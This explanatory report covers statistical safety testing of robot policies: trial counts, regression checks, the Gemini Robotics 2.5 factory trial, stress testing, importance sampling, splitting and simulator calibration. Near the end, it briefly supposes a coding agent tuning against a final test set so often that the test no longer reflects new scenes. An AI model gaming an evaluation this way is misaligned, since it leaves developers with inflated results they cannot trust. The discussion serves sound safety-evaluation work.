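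Test conditions also have to match those of real use. Thomas (2016), in a mailing-list discussion of RAND's work, points out that test cars have to drive under "the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human drivers they are compared with. If one real run of the warehouse robot in 10,000 involves a kneeling person, as in the earlier example, there is a 3% chance that 300 trials drawn at random from real use include one. If no harm occurred in those trials, developers could still put an upper limit of 1% on the overall rate of harm, but they would learn almost nothing about the danger to people who kneel, so they have to test that case on purpose.

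### What a retrained policy can inherit

Retraining violates the last assumption. If version 1 completes 30,000 runs without hurting anyone, the upper limit on its rate of harm is one in 10,000. But those runs didn't test version 2, which may have regressions. A company that released a new version every month and wanted to show that each one's rate was at most one in a million would need almost 70 robots running tests around the clock.

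Some of the evidence from before retraining is still useful. Retraining doesn't alter the brakes, so measurements of how far a loaded robot travels after a stop command remain valid. Failure rates for the laser scanner and records of how often people kneel, run or carry ladders in the aisles also remain valid. A safety filter's record carries over less well, even if nobody has changed the filter, because the new policy might make the robot approach people faster and trigger the filter in situations that never arose under the old policy.

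Developers can also measure how much the new policy differs from the old one by feeding it the sensor recordings from old runs and comparing its proposed actions with what the old policy did. As long as the two policies choose the same actions, they have the same results. The new policy can therefore add harm only in runs where it departs from the old one at some point:

$$H_{\text{new}} \le H_{\text{old}} + D$$

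where $D$ is the probability of such a departure during a run. Suppose the new version departs from the old one in 600 of the 30,000 recorded runs, or 2%. The limit on its rate of harm is then a little over 2%, which is far too high for release. But the developers now have 600 specific moments to examine, and they can spend their hardware trials on situations like those.

The inequality is exact only if the actions are identical, and two neural networks rarely choose exactly the same speed. Developers have to decide how small a difference to ignore, and differences of a few millimetres can add up over a run. The comparison is therefore a good way to choose tests but a weaker basis for a guarantee.

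### Comparing two versions with fewer trials

Developers often want to know whether a new version is better than the old one before they ask whether it is safe enough. Showing that it is better can take far fewer trials if the difference is large.

A conventional test fixes the number of trials in advance. If the developers plan 50 trials of each version, they have to run all 50, even if one version is obviously ahead after 15. If the result is still unclear after 50, they can't run 10 more and test again, because each extra look at the data makes it more likely that they will find a winner by chance. In simulations, Snyder and colleagues applied a standard test after every trial and wrongly found a winner more often than the test's stated limit of 5%.

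Their own method, STEP, lets developers check the results after every trial. The developers first choose the maximum number of trials they will run and how much risk they will accept of declaring one version better when it isn't. A program then goes through every possible score, such as 6 successes for the old version and 14 for the new one after 15 trials each. It calculates how likely each score would be if the two versions were equally good, then marks the least likely scores as stopping points, adding as many as it can without exceeding the permitted risk.

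With a maximum of 50 trials and a 5% risk, the program may use another 0.1 percentage points of risk at each step. At each step of the test, the developers run both versions once, look up the score, and either stop or continue. If they reach the maximum without hitting a stopping point, the test is inconclusive.

| What the researchers compared | Success rates | Trials of each before a verdict |
|---|---|---|
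| Folding a towel, after less and more training | 56% and 92% | 19 |
| Wiping up a spill, with changed and familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 8 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, with two different models | 68% and 76% | no verdict after 100 |
| Stacking a cube in simulation, with two different models | 0% and 3% | 225 |

Snyder and colleagues ran 50 towel-folding trials of each version, but 31 of each turned out to be unnecessary. The spill test compared one policy's performance under different conditions, and eight trials in each condition were enough to confirm that the policy did much worse with a different towel and mug. For the carrot task, Snyder and colleagues calculate that researchers would need to allow for about 500 trials to confirm a difference of eight percentage points, around 10 times as many as they normally run.

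STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than the best existing methods that also let testers check the results repeatedly during testing. Its advantage was greatest on the cube task, where the other two methods needed 329 and 417 trials.

That task is also the closest to a rare hazard. If success and failure are swapped, it becomes a comparison between a robot that never hits the dummy and one that hits it 3% of the time, which should take about as many trials to settle. Rarer events require far more trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new version hurts someone in two runs out of 10,000 instead of one, developers would need about 185,000 trials of each version with a conventional fixed-size test. A better stopping rule can reduce that number, but not to one that a single robot could complete between releases.

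An inconclusive test does not rule out a regression. Snyder and colleagues also tested one model on the carrot task with distracting objects present in 20% of trials, and then in 40%. Success fell from 68% to 59%, but 100 trials of each were too few to show whether the difference was real. The results were consistent with anything from a small improvement to a drop of about 22 percentage points. A developer checking for regressions should therefore require evidence that the new version is worse by no more than some small margin, and keep testing if the result is unclear.

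Checking many scenarios raises the risk of false alarms. With 20 separate comparisons at a 5% risk each, one on average will show a change that isn't there. Snyder and colleagues divided the permitted risk among the tasks, allowing 1% for each of three simulated tasks, for a total of 3%. STEP still needs independent trials, and it treats each result only as a success or failure, so a gentle bump and a full-speed crash would count the same.

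### The 96% from the Mercedes-Benz trial

Google DeepMind released a new vision-language-action model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, on 10 November 2026 (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*). A trial with Mercedes-Benz had a 96% success rate. *Google DeepMind presenta Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Abel, 2026) describes the trial, which took place on active production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo 2 took metal parts out of randomly filled crates and put them in trays in the order the cars on the line needed them. Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the robot's arms and hands, while another model kept track of the job.

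The result is impressive for a humanoid in a working factory. Abel notes that a person does the same job with almost no errors, and that Google DeepMind presents the trial as a proof of concept, not a deployment.

The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), reports that the company didn't disclose how many trials the 96% was based on, how long the task took or how fast the line was moving. Blanco (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, an article on the blog of the web-hosting company Donweb, found no public protocol for the trial and no independent measurement. Without a protocol, outsiders can't tell whether dropping a part and picking it up again counted as a failure, or how a trial was scored when a worker stepped in to help.

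It is also unclear what counts as one success. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) gives the figure as the success rate for "pick-and-pack operations". If an operation is a single part and a tray holds 10 parts, about 66% of trays would be completely right. If an operation is a whole tray, the robot handled about 99.6% of parts correctly.

The uncertainty depends heavily on the number of trials. The table shows what a 96% score would mean for three possible trial counts. For the last column, we also assume that none of the trials harmed anyone.

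| Trials | Successes | 95% range for the true success rate | 95% upper limit on the rate of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 48 | 86.5% to 98.9% | 5.8% |
| 500 | 480 | 93.9% to 97.4% | 0.6% |
| 5,000 | 4,800 | 95.4% to 96.5% | 0.06% |

After 50 trials, the robot's true failure rate could be as low as one in 90 attempts or as high as one in 7. After 5,000, a factory manager would know the success rate closely enough to plan around it, but the limit on harm would still be weak. Even 5,000 harmless trials couldn't rule out a harm rate of 0.06%, which at one operation a minute would mean that someone gets hurt about every 28 hours of running time. Nothing suggests that the real rate is anywhere near that high.

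More trials in the same two factories would also reveal little about other jobs. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) lists the same model's success rates in laboratory tests: 93% for closing a toolbox, 75% for taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table, and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. The previous model did much worse on all three tasks and never completed the toolbox or dustpan task.

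### Counting harm and weighing it

The 4% of failures in the Mercedes-Benz trial is not an upper limit on harm, because harm could also have occurred in the other 96%. A sorting test would record a failure if Apollo 2 dropped a bracket, which loses the factory only a few seconds, but a success if it put the bracket in the right tray while its elbow hit a colleague. Sinha and colleagues give a milder example, in which a robot picks up a bag of chips as planned but grips so hard that it crushes them. Developers therefore need to check every trial for harm, whether or not the robot finished its job.

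They also need to record how bad the harm was. One way to combine the results is to give each level of severity a weight and add up

$$S = \sum_k w_k\, r_k$$

where $r_k$ is the rate of events at severity level $k$ and $w_k$ is the weight. Here are some invented results for two versions of the warehouse robot, with 100,000 runs each.

| Event | Weight | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light touch | 1 | 200 | 50 |
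| Bruise | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Broken bone | 1,000 | 0 | 1 |
| **Number of events** | | **210** | **61** |
| **Weighted total** | | **300** | **1,150** |

Version B has fewer than a third as many events, but its weighted total is nearly four times as high. That result depends on someone's judgement that a broken bone is as bad as 1,000 light touches. With a weight of 100, version B has a slightly lower total, 250 against 300. Developers should publish the counts as well as the total, so that people who disagree with the weights can apply their own.

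Weighting also makes the total depend most on the events that the test measures least precisely. Version A broke no bones in 100,000 runs, but by the $3/n$ rule its true rate could be as high as three in 100,000, which would add 3,000 to its total. The whole difference between the versions comes from one accident that might have been bad luck.

Milder events are common enough to measure, so developers can try to use them to estimate how often severe ones happen. Bishop (2016), in the message Thomas was replying to, suggested counting driverless cars' crashes instead of deaths. That would take about 1 million miles, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each, rather than 275 million miles. Bishop reasoned that driverless cars will still have the seat belts and airbags that keep many crashes from becoming fatal.

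The shortcut works if the robot's crashes are no more violent than the ones used for comparison. A new version of the warehouse robot might touch people half as often at walking pace but occasionally fail to detect someone and hit them at full speed. The number of contacts would fall even though the robot had become more dangerous. If the robot also logs the speed and force of each contact, its developers could spot the change after a few hard impacts, long before enough people had broken bones to compare injury rates.

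## How do developers find dangerous situations that almost never occur?

If a person steps out in front of the warehouse robot in one run out of 10,000, the other 9,999 runs of random testing don't test how the robot responds. In a simulator, developers control when people step out, how wet the floor is and which camera images go missing, so a computer can search for the combinations that end in a collision. The searches described here cover accidents, not deliberate attempts to attack or trick the robot.

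### Three different tasks

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, use the word disturbance for anything in the simulated surroundings that can upset the system under test. Let $x$ stand for all the disturbances in one run, and $p(x)$ for the probability of that combination in real use. The survey separates three tasks:

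- Falsification means finding any $x$ that makes the robot fail.
- Most-likely failure analysis means finding the $x$ with the highest $p(x)$ among those that make it fail.
- Failure probability estimation means calculating how often the robot fails overall:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \sum_x p(x)\,\mathbb{1}[\text{the robot fails under } x]$$

where the last term is 1 if the robot fails and 0 if it doesn't.

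Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. Suppose robot A hits people in only one situation, which comes up in one run out of 100,000. Robot B hits them in 1,000 different situations, each of which comes up in one run out of a million. Falsification would find a collision for both robots. Robot A's most likely collision is 10 times as probable as any of robot B's, so robot A looks worse by that measure. But robot B hits someone in one run out of 1,000, 100 times as often as robot A. To fix robot B, its developers need to know which situations cause the collisions as well as how often they happen.

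Most of these searches rely on a measure of how close a run came to failure, often the smallest distance between the robot and a person. In the earlier braking example, the robot stopped with 69 centimetres to spare on a dry floor in good light, but with only 8 centimetres on a wet floor and 9 in dim light. A search that moves toward conditions with smaller margins will soon try the wet floor and dim light together and find the collision.

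How developers measure danger affects which failures they find. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) calculated the time to a collision from the centre of the car. Their search produced many sideswipes, because another vehicle can get closer to the centre of a car from the side than from the front or back.

### Adaptive stress testing

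In adaptive stress testing, or AST, a second policy chooses the disturbances, and reinforcement learning trains it to make the robot fail. The robot's own policy stays fixed. At each step $t$, the second policy receives the reward

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the robot has hit someone} \\ -\lambda & \text{if the run ends without a collision} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

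where $s_t$ is the state of the simulated warehouse, $x_t$ is the disturbance chosen for that step and $\lambda$ is a large penalty. The logarithm is close to 0 for an ordinary event and strongly negative for a rare one. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among the runs that end in a collision, the most probable one earns the highest total.

Suppose $\lambda$ is 100 and each step lasts 0.3 seconds. The robot is driving at 2 metres per second in good light. At some point in a run, the second policy can make a person step out 1.5 metres ahead (probability 1 in 100), put a wet patch in the robot's path (1 in 20), or remove the camera images for one step (1 in 50). Uneventful steps cost almost nothing. Four of its attempts might look like this:

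| Disturbances chosen | Probability | Result | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person steps out | 1 in 100 | robot stops in time | −104.6 |
| Person steps out, no images for three steps | 1 in 12.5 million | collision | −16.3 |
| Person steps out, no images for two steps | 1 in 250,000 | collision | −12.4 |
| Person steps out on a wet patch, no images for one step | 1 in 100,000 | collision | −11.5 |

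The second attempt finds a collision, and the next two find more likely collisions. The robot would have coped with either the wet patch or one step of missing images by itself. Trying every possibility would take far too long, because four options at each of 20 steps give about a trillion runs.

AST is designed for failures that develop over time. When the conditions stay fixed during a run, a simpler search may be enough. *ROBOGATE* (2026) describes a test for robot policies that concentrates its runs near the boundary between conditions where a policy works and those where it fails. It then fits a formula for the risk, which developers can turn into operating limits. For the warehouse robot, such a limit might be a maximum speed for each level of floor friction.

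AST tends to find the same failure again and again. Once the second policy has learned to cause a crash by combining a wet patch with missing images, any less likely crash earns a lower reward, so it keeps producing small variations on the first one. Corso and colleagues mention also rewarding the policy for trying new situations.

Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, try to recover the whole range of failures instead. Their method works backwards from collisions to estimate $P_{\text{fail}}(s)$, the probability that a collision will follow from state $s$. It then chooses each disturbance with probability

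$$q(x \mid s) = \frac{p(x \mid s)\,P_{\text{fail}}(s')}{P_{\text{fail}}(s)}$$

where $s'$ is the state that the disturbance leads to. Suppose that a person steps out with probability 0.01, which leads to a collision half the time, and that a box falls into the aisle with probability 0.001, which always does. If nothing else can cause a collision, $P_{\text{fail}}(s)$ is 0.005 + 0.001, or 0.006. The method chooses the person in five runs out of six and the box in the sixth, so developers see both failures, in their true proportions.

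The researchers tested this method on a simulated car turning left across traffic, and it found many more crashes than random testing. In one crash, another driver signalled a turn but went straight on, and the car pulled out too early. The calculation is practical only for small scenes, so for five vehicles the researchers solved each pair separately and trained a network to combine the results. They also let only one of the other drivers do something unexpected at each step, which rules out crashes that require two drivers to act unexpectedly at the same time.

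AST's other well-known fault is that it finds crashes no robot could have avoided. A robot moving at 2 metres per second on a dry floor needs 41 centimetres to stop, even if it brakes instantly, so it can't stop in time if someone steps out 35 centimetres ahead. One remedy the survey describes for driving tests is to penalise the search when it makes other road users break traffic laws. Developers can also repeat each crash with a controller that brakes the moment the person appears, and set aside the crashes that still happen.

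Developers should be careful about which cases they set aside, though. A robot that had approached the same side passage at 1 metre per second would have stopped in 30 centimetres, so the policy may have made its mistake several seconds before the person appeared. O'Kelly and colleagues consider blame partly subjective, so they count every crash regardless of fault and estimate how probable it is.

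### Importance sampling

Estimating that probability requires knowing how often the test conditions occur in real use. In importance sampling, developers make a hazard common in the test and then correct for having done so. Each run gets the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

where $q(x)$ is the probability of those disturbances in the test. Suppose a person steps out once in 10,000 runs in real use, but in half of 1,000 test runs. Each test run with such a person has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5, or 0.0002. If the robot hits the person in 50 of them, the estimated rate of collisions is

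$$\hat P_{\text{fail}} = \frac{50 \times 0.0002}{1{,}000} = 0.00001$$

or one in 100,000. The 95% range is roughly 0.7 to 1.3 in 100,000. Random testing would need about 5 million runs to be as precise.

The calculation depends on the assumption that people step out once in 10,000 runs. If they really step out once in 1,000 runs, the weight should be 0.002 and the true rate of collisions is one in 10,000, ten times the estimate. The simulation would not reveal the mistake, because the test runs would look the same, so developers have to measure the frequency in a real warehouse. If they recorded 30,000 runs and saw three people step out, the true frequency could be anywhere from 0.2 to 2.9 in 10,000. This uncertainty about people's behaviour is much larger than the uncertainty from the simulation. A wrong frequency matters less for falsification, because the 50 collisions are still real faults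 that developers can fix.

Runs that the test makes rarer than in real use cause a different problem. Each of the 500 runs in which nobody steps out has a weight of about 2. If the robot hit someone in one of them, perhaps a person standing in plain view, that collision would add 0.002 to the estimate, 200 times as much as the other 50 collisions combined. If the test left out people standing in plain view, the estimate would miss those collisions no matter how many runs the developers did.

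In a long test run, the weights for the separate steps multiply. If the real chance of a disturbance is 1 in 100 at each of 20 steps, and the test raises it to 1 in 2, a run with no disturbances has a weight of $(0.99/0.5)^{20}$, or about 860,000. A single failure in such a run would dominate the estimate. Corso and colleagues treat large weights as a warning sign, and one remedy they describe is to combine the estimate with one from ordinary random testing.

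The savings are also smaller when nobody knows in advance what causes the crashes. O'Kelly and colleagues used the cross-entropy method, which runs a batch of simulations, picks out the most dangerous, makes similar ones more likely in the next batch, and repeats. They simulated the self-driving car under test and five other vehicles, with drivers modelled on recorded traffic, on a 2-kilometre stretch of motorway in California. The search could change the vehicles' positions and speeds and about 400 numbers controlling the other drivers' behaviour. It ended up boxing the car in and making the vehicles behind it 20% faster.

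This produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as the same number of random runs, a useful gain but far smaller than the several-thousandfold improvement in the warehouse example. For one event with a frequency of about one in 100,000, a test of 100,000 random runs had a standard error of 14 per million, and importance sampling reduced it to 9 per million.

Researchers have since used the method on learned robot policies. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) studies a policy that makes the four-legged Go2 robot walk over uneven ground in simulation. The researchers point out that as a policy improves, the same number of random runs turns up fewer failures. To find more, they trained a small network on past falls to score 10,000 candidate pieces of terrain by risk, then chose the risky ones more often.

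The network's score ranks the risks but is not an accurate probability. The estimate doesn't need one, because its weights depend only on how often the test chose each piece of terrain, which the program can record. A poor score makes the estimate less precise but not systematically wrong, as long as every piece has some chance of being chosen. He and colleagues guarantee this by making part of the choice at random. They also use the dangerous runs for further training.

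Developers can also use the earlier versions of a policy that many rounds of training produce. Corso and colleagues describe a method that draws on these weaker versions, which fail more often but in related ways. Developers train a classifier on those failures to predict which disturbances are dangerous, then concentrate on similar ones when they test the final version. This would work less well for regressions, which are failures the earlier versions didn't have.

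A weighted estimate also needs an upper limit before anyone can compare it with a safety standard. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) derives one that holds for a finite number of runs, serving the same purpose as the $3/n$ rule for random tests. This limit can't correct for a wrong figure for how often people step out.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting breaks a very rare event into a series of fairly common ones. Developers might start with 1,000 random runs of the warehouse robot and keep the 100 in which it came closest to a person, perhaps all within 3 metres. To bring the total back to 1,000, the program copies these runs up to the moment the robot crossed the 3-metre line and continues each copy with new random disturbances. It then keeps the closest 100, perhaps all within 2 metres, and repeats the process until it has runs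 in which the robot hits the person.

If $d$ is the closest distance in a run and $d_1 > d_2 > \dots > d_K$ are the thresholds, the probability of a collision is

$$P_{\text{fail}} = P(d < d_1) \times P(d < d_2 \mid d < d_1) \times \dots \times P(d < d_K \mid d < d_{K-1})$$

If there are six stages and one run in 10 passes each stage, the estimated probability of a collision is $0.1^6$, or one in a million. This takes 5,500 runs: 1,000 for the first stage and 900 new ones for each of the other five. A random test of 5,500 runs would have only about a 0.5% chance of including a collision. Under ideal conditions, the splitting estimate would have a relative standard error of about 23%. Random testing would need more than 18 million runs to be as precise.

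Splitting needs a simulator that can save a run in the middle and continue it in several ways. The method also needs a realistic $p(x)$, because the program draws its random disturbances from that distribution.

In *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024) checked the splitting method against a large random test. A simulated self-driving car had to change lanes around an obstacle, using a laser-based detector that sometimes missed vehicles or misjudged their position. They estimated how often the car would break each of four traffic rules. They started splitting with 250 runs and gave a version of importance sampling based on the cross-entropy method 10 batches of 250 runs.

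| Rule | 100,000 random runs | Splitting | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 0.91% | 0.88% | 0.0007% |
| Don't brake unnecessarily | 0.20% | 0.15% | almost 0 |
| Don't hold up traffic | 0.36% | 0.47% | almost 0 |
| Don't drive faster than traffic on the left | 0.0048% | 0.035% | 0 |

Splitting's estimates were close to the random test's for the first three rules. For the rule broken least often, its estimate was about seven times too high, but the random test saw only around five violations of that rule, so the reference figure is uncertain too. Importance sampling was wrong by orders of magnitude because it had learned to produce a small set of extremely unlikely violations, which had tiny weights, and had missed the more common ones. An importance sampler can therefore cause more and more failures in the test while its estimate gets worse. A weakness of splitting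 is that its results depended on how many runs the researchers discarded at each stage.

Splitting doesn't always beat random testing. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) compared both with a new method, which replaces splitting's hard thresholds with gradual ones and uses the slope of the safety measure to steer towards failures. Within each task, every method used the same number of simulator calls, between 50,000 and 100,000. The table shows the average squared error of each estimate relative to the true failure rate, so a value of 1 corresponds to being off by about 100%.

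| Task | Random testing | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing a rocket in gusty wind | 1.10 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Driving an underpowered car up a hill | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| Car racing, first learned policy | 1.09 | 1.02 | 0.23 |
| Car racing, second learned policy | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.12 |

Splitting greatly improved the estimate for the rocket, barely improved it for the racing policies, and made it worse for the car on the hill, where the failures form an irregular region that is hard to explore. On the racing tasks, neural bridge sampling gave estimates as good as those from about five and eight times as many random runs.

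Those two racing policies show why developers need such estimates. Their average scores were almost the same, at 903 and 899. But the first drove disastrously, scoring under 150, in about 2.5 of every 100,000 runs, compared with about 0.95 for the second. Comparing only their averages would have slightly favoured the first policy, even though it failed badly more than twice as often.

Splitting can also get stuck on one type of failure. Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, explain that when failures lie in several separate regions, the surviving runs can become trapped in one of them and give a wrong estimate of the total failure probability. Suppose the warehouse robot can also hurt people by toppling its load onto someone a metre away. A search that keeps only the runs in which the robot comes closest to a person would discard the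 toppling runs early. Kanjilal and Bect address this by keeping survivors in several directions at every stage. They tested their method on numerical examples, not on robots.

### Predictive red teaming

All these methods need a simulator that can run the policy thousands of times. For policies that work from camera images, building an accurate simulator of a new place can take months. Red teaming means deliberately searching for conditions in which a system fails. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to do some of this searching with edited photographs.

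The RoboART system starts with pictures from the robot's own cameras. An image generator makes a change described in words, such as adding a person beside the table. A second model compares four versions of each edit and picks the best, or discards the picture if none is right. RoboART then feeds each edited picture to the policy and compares the network's internal numbers with those for the training pictures. If they are far apart, it marks the picture as unusual. The predicted success rate is the share of pictures it doesn't mark.

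Under ordinary conditions, the researchers' two policies for picking up objects with a robot arm each succeeded about 65% of the time, so the researchers set the threshold to mark about 35% of ordinary pictures. If RoboART marked 90% of the pictures with a particular change, it would predict a 10% success rate under that change.

They checked its predictions in more than 500 trials on a real arm, covering 12 changes: three colours of light, three colours of table, four distracting objects, a person standing close to the table, and a table of a different height. The predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. The predicted ranking of the changes from most to least harmful also matched the real ranking well, with correlations of 0.8 and 0.7. With only about 20 trials for each change, chance could easily move a measured success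 rate by 10 points, so a better method might not have appeared much more accurate.

RoboART correctly predicted that the table's height would matter much more than a person close to the table, which would have been hard to guess. Changing the height by a few centimetres cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, although its training had included objects in many positions. The person's presence made almost no difference.

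That result is about whether the arm picks things up, not whether it would hit the person. RoboART also can't predict the effect of anything a camera doesn't show, such as an object being heavier than it looks. It uses only the first picture of each run. It is best suited to deciding which conditions to test first on hardware.

### Generated hazards

A world model is a learned model that predicts what a robot would see next after a given action. It can produce a video of what happens after the robot moves, which a still picture can't show. *StressDream* (2026) describes a method that steers a world model towards bad outcomes. Given the same robot actions, the steered model shows the object slipping or the grasp failing more often than an ordinary world model would.

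The method also predicted failure for some recorded runs that had succeeded. These may be false alarms, or the robot may have been lucky, for instance if a cup was closer to tipping over than it looked on camera. *StressDream* therefore doesn't count them all as errors. This makes the method hard to evaluate, because a world model that always predicted failure would also catch every real failure. The method didn't predict failure for every successful run, though. Developers would still have to check that an imagined accident is physically possible, and they couldn't use a deliberately pessimistic video to estimate how often it would happen.

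Other generated tests introduce errors into the robot's own movements. *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* (2026) introduces RoboStress, which tests vision-language-action models in simulation when the robot doesn't carry out their commands exactly. For the warehouse robot, a similar test might make one wheel turn slightly less than the policy commanded. The paper cautions that the higher success rates it reports under such errors are not safety guarantees.

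### What the list of disturbances leaves out

A search can test only the disturbances that its developers have listed and its simulator can produce. In Innes and Ramamoorthy's lane-change test, only the detector's errors varied from run to run. The other vehicles always started in the same places and behaved in the same way, so the estimates don't include crashes caused by an unpredictable driver.

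Even a mathematical proof covers only the conditions it assumes. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues tested a neural network that drives a car up a hill. Other researchers had proved that the network would always reach a certain score from a range of starting positions if the car started at rest. When the car instead started with a small random speed, the network fell short of that score in 1.6 of every 100,000 runs.

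Corso and colleagues describe ways to measure how evenly the tested runs fill the space of possible disturbances, which developers can use to decide when to stop searching. But a search that fully covered friction, lighting and walking speed would still miss the forklift trucks from the earlier example, unless someone had put them in the simulator.

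## Does passing a test in simulation predict what the robot will do in the world?

Developers searching the simulated warehouse for collisions may eventually stop finding any. Before they let the robot drive among people based on that result, they need to know whether the test scenes differed from the training scenes and whether the simulator's results match what happens on a real warehouse floor.

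### Building a held-out test

A held-out condition is one that developers keep out of training and use only for testing. The easiest way to get some is to set aside a random share of the generated scenes, but these will closely resemble the training scenes. Suppose developers build 10,000 scenes from 50 simulated people and 20 aisles, with 10 scenes for each person in each aisle, and keep a fifth for testing. For a typical test scene, the policy will have trained on about seven others with the same person in the same aisle, so a policy that had partly memorised the aisles would still do well.

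Developers can make the test harder by keeping whole kinds of condition out of training, such as one aisle layout, one make of trolley, or everyone who kneels. But the robot then can't practise on them, and developers don't want to release a robot that has never practised with kneeling people. One way round this is to train several temporary policies, each with a different kind of condition left out, and test each on the kind it missed. The developers of the CrossSafe filter did this with five robot arms. The final policy can then train on everything. The results show how well the training method copes with new kinds of condition, but the final policy is different from the ones tested and still needs its own test.

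Changing one factor at a time shows which factor causes collisions. If collisions rise from 1% to 8% when only the lighting changes, the developers know to look at the cameras. They then have to change several factors together, because one factor can worsen the effect of another. Suppose a wet floor adds two percentage points to the collision rate and dim light adds three. Together they should add about five, so if they add 40, each is making the other worse. The six factors listed for the warehouse robot, with ten values each, have a million combinations, but 121 well-chosen scenes are enough to include every possible pair of values. Those scenes can still miss failures that need three factors at once, and developers have to run each scene more than once to catch pairs that cause collisions only occasionally.

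The test scenes also have to be new to the system that is learning. In its humanoid test, Artificial Analysis scores language models on ten scenes per task, which differ from the practice episodes in task details, room and lighting. Ten scenes are enough to identify a model that has only written down one room's layout, but each success or failure moves the score by 10 points.

### How tuning uses up a test

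A test set becomes less reliable the more developers use it to choose between policies, even if nobody trains on it. Suppose the developers try 20 different rewards, and all 20 resulting policies have a true rate of hitting the dummy in 5% of scenes. In a test of 200 scenes, each policy should have about 10 collisions, but the luckiest will typically have about five. If the developers choose that policy and publish its score from the same test, they will report a collision rate of 2.5%, half the true one. On 200 new scenes, the policy should have about 10 collisions.

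Developers also learn from the failures they see. If they watch the robot hit a dummy beside a blue trolley and adjust the reward until it no longer does so, they have in effect used that scene for training.

The cost can be calculated for a test that the chosen policy passes without a single collision. If the tuning process could have produced any of $M$ different policies, the 95% upper limit on the chosen one's collision rate is roughly

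$$\frac{\ln M + 3}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of scenes. With $M = 1$, this is the $3/n$ rule again.

| How developers used the test | $M$ | Upper limit after 3,000 scenes with no collision |
|---|---|---|
| Tested one policy once | 1 | 0.1% |
| Tested 20 policies, all finished beforehand | 20 | 0.2% |
| Tested 20 in turn, revising each after learning only whether the last one had improved | about 1 million | 0.6% |

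In the last row, each test has two possible results that lead to different next versions, so the number of possible versions roughly doubles with each test. These are worst-case limits, and the real damage is usually smaller. But if the developers see which scenes failed, $M$ becomes so large that the formula gives no useful limit.

To avoid tuning a robot to its final test, developers usually keep two sets of test scenes. They can use the first as often as they like while tuning, but use the second only on a version they intend to release. If the robot fails a scene in the second set, they move that scene to the first and write a replacement. Keeping the sets separate matters more when coding agents do the tuning. Claude ran more than 70 experiments in Khandelwal and Gupta's walking project, and an agent with unlimited access to the final test would tune against it so often in one night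 that the test would no longer show how the robot handles new scenes.

### Ranking policies and measuring failure rates

Even a fresh test set gives only simulated results. These can show which of several policies is best without accurately showing how often any of them fails. Here are invented results for three versions of the warehouse robot.

| Policy | Simulated collisions per 1,000 runs | Real collisions per 1,000 runs |
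|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 18 |

The simulator ranks the policies in the correct order. The correlation between the two columns is 0.99, where 1 would mean the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. But every simulated rate is at most a quarter of the real rate. If the standard for release is at most 5 collisions per 1,000 runs, all three policies meet it in simulation, but only A does in reality.

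Correlation can't detect this kind of error. If the simulated rate equals $a$ plus $b$ times the real rate, the correlation is exactly 1 for any $a$ and any positive $b$. A simulator is calibrated if its rates match the real ones, and only real trials can show whether they do. The RoboBuilder project came closer to measuring calibration when it found that 66% of the designs that passed in its corrected simulator also worked in reality.

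An accurate ranking is still useful, because developers can use it to choose which version to test on hardware. But rankings can also be wrong if a simulator's error helps one policy more than another. For example, too much friction in the simulated floor raises the score of a policy that brakes late more than that of one that slows down early.

### The Veo study

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough published comparison of generated videos with real trials. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team turned the company's video generator, Veo 2, into a world model and checked its predictions in more than 1,600 trials on real two-armed robots.

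They trained Veo further on robot recordings until it could use a picture of the scene and a planned series of arm positions to generate the pictures that would follow. The robot has four cameras, one above the table, one at the side and one on each wrist, so the model generates all four views together. A policy uses the generated pictures to choose its next movements, the model generates the pictures that would result, and the cycle continues for eight seconds. People then watched each video and marked it as a success or a failure.

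To test ordinary conditions, the researchers used five tasks, such as putting a snack bar into the top pocket of a lunch bag. They varied the positions of the objects, the clutter and the backdrop. They also varied the instructions by rewording them, adding typos, translating them or making them more or less specific. This gave 80 combinations of scene and instruction. They tested eight versions of Gemini Robotics On-Device on these combinations, both in generated video and on the robots.

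The video model put the eight versions in nearly the right order, and its predicted success rates rose and fell in line with the real ones. To score the ranking, the researchers used a measure called mean maximum rank violation:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{j}\ |R_i - R_j| \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{the simulator puts } i \text{ and } j \text{ in the wrong order}]$$

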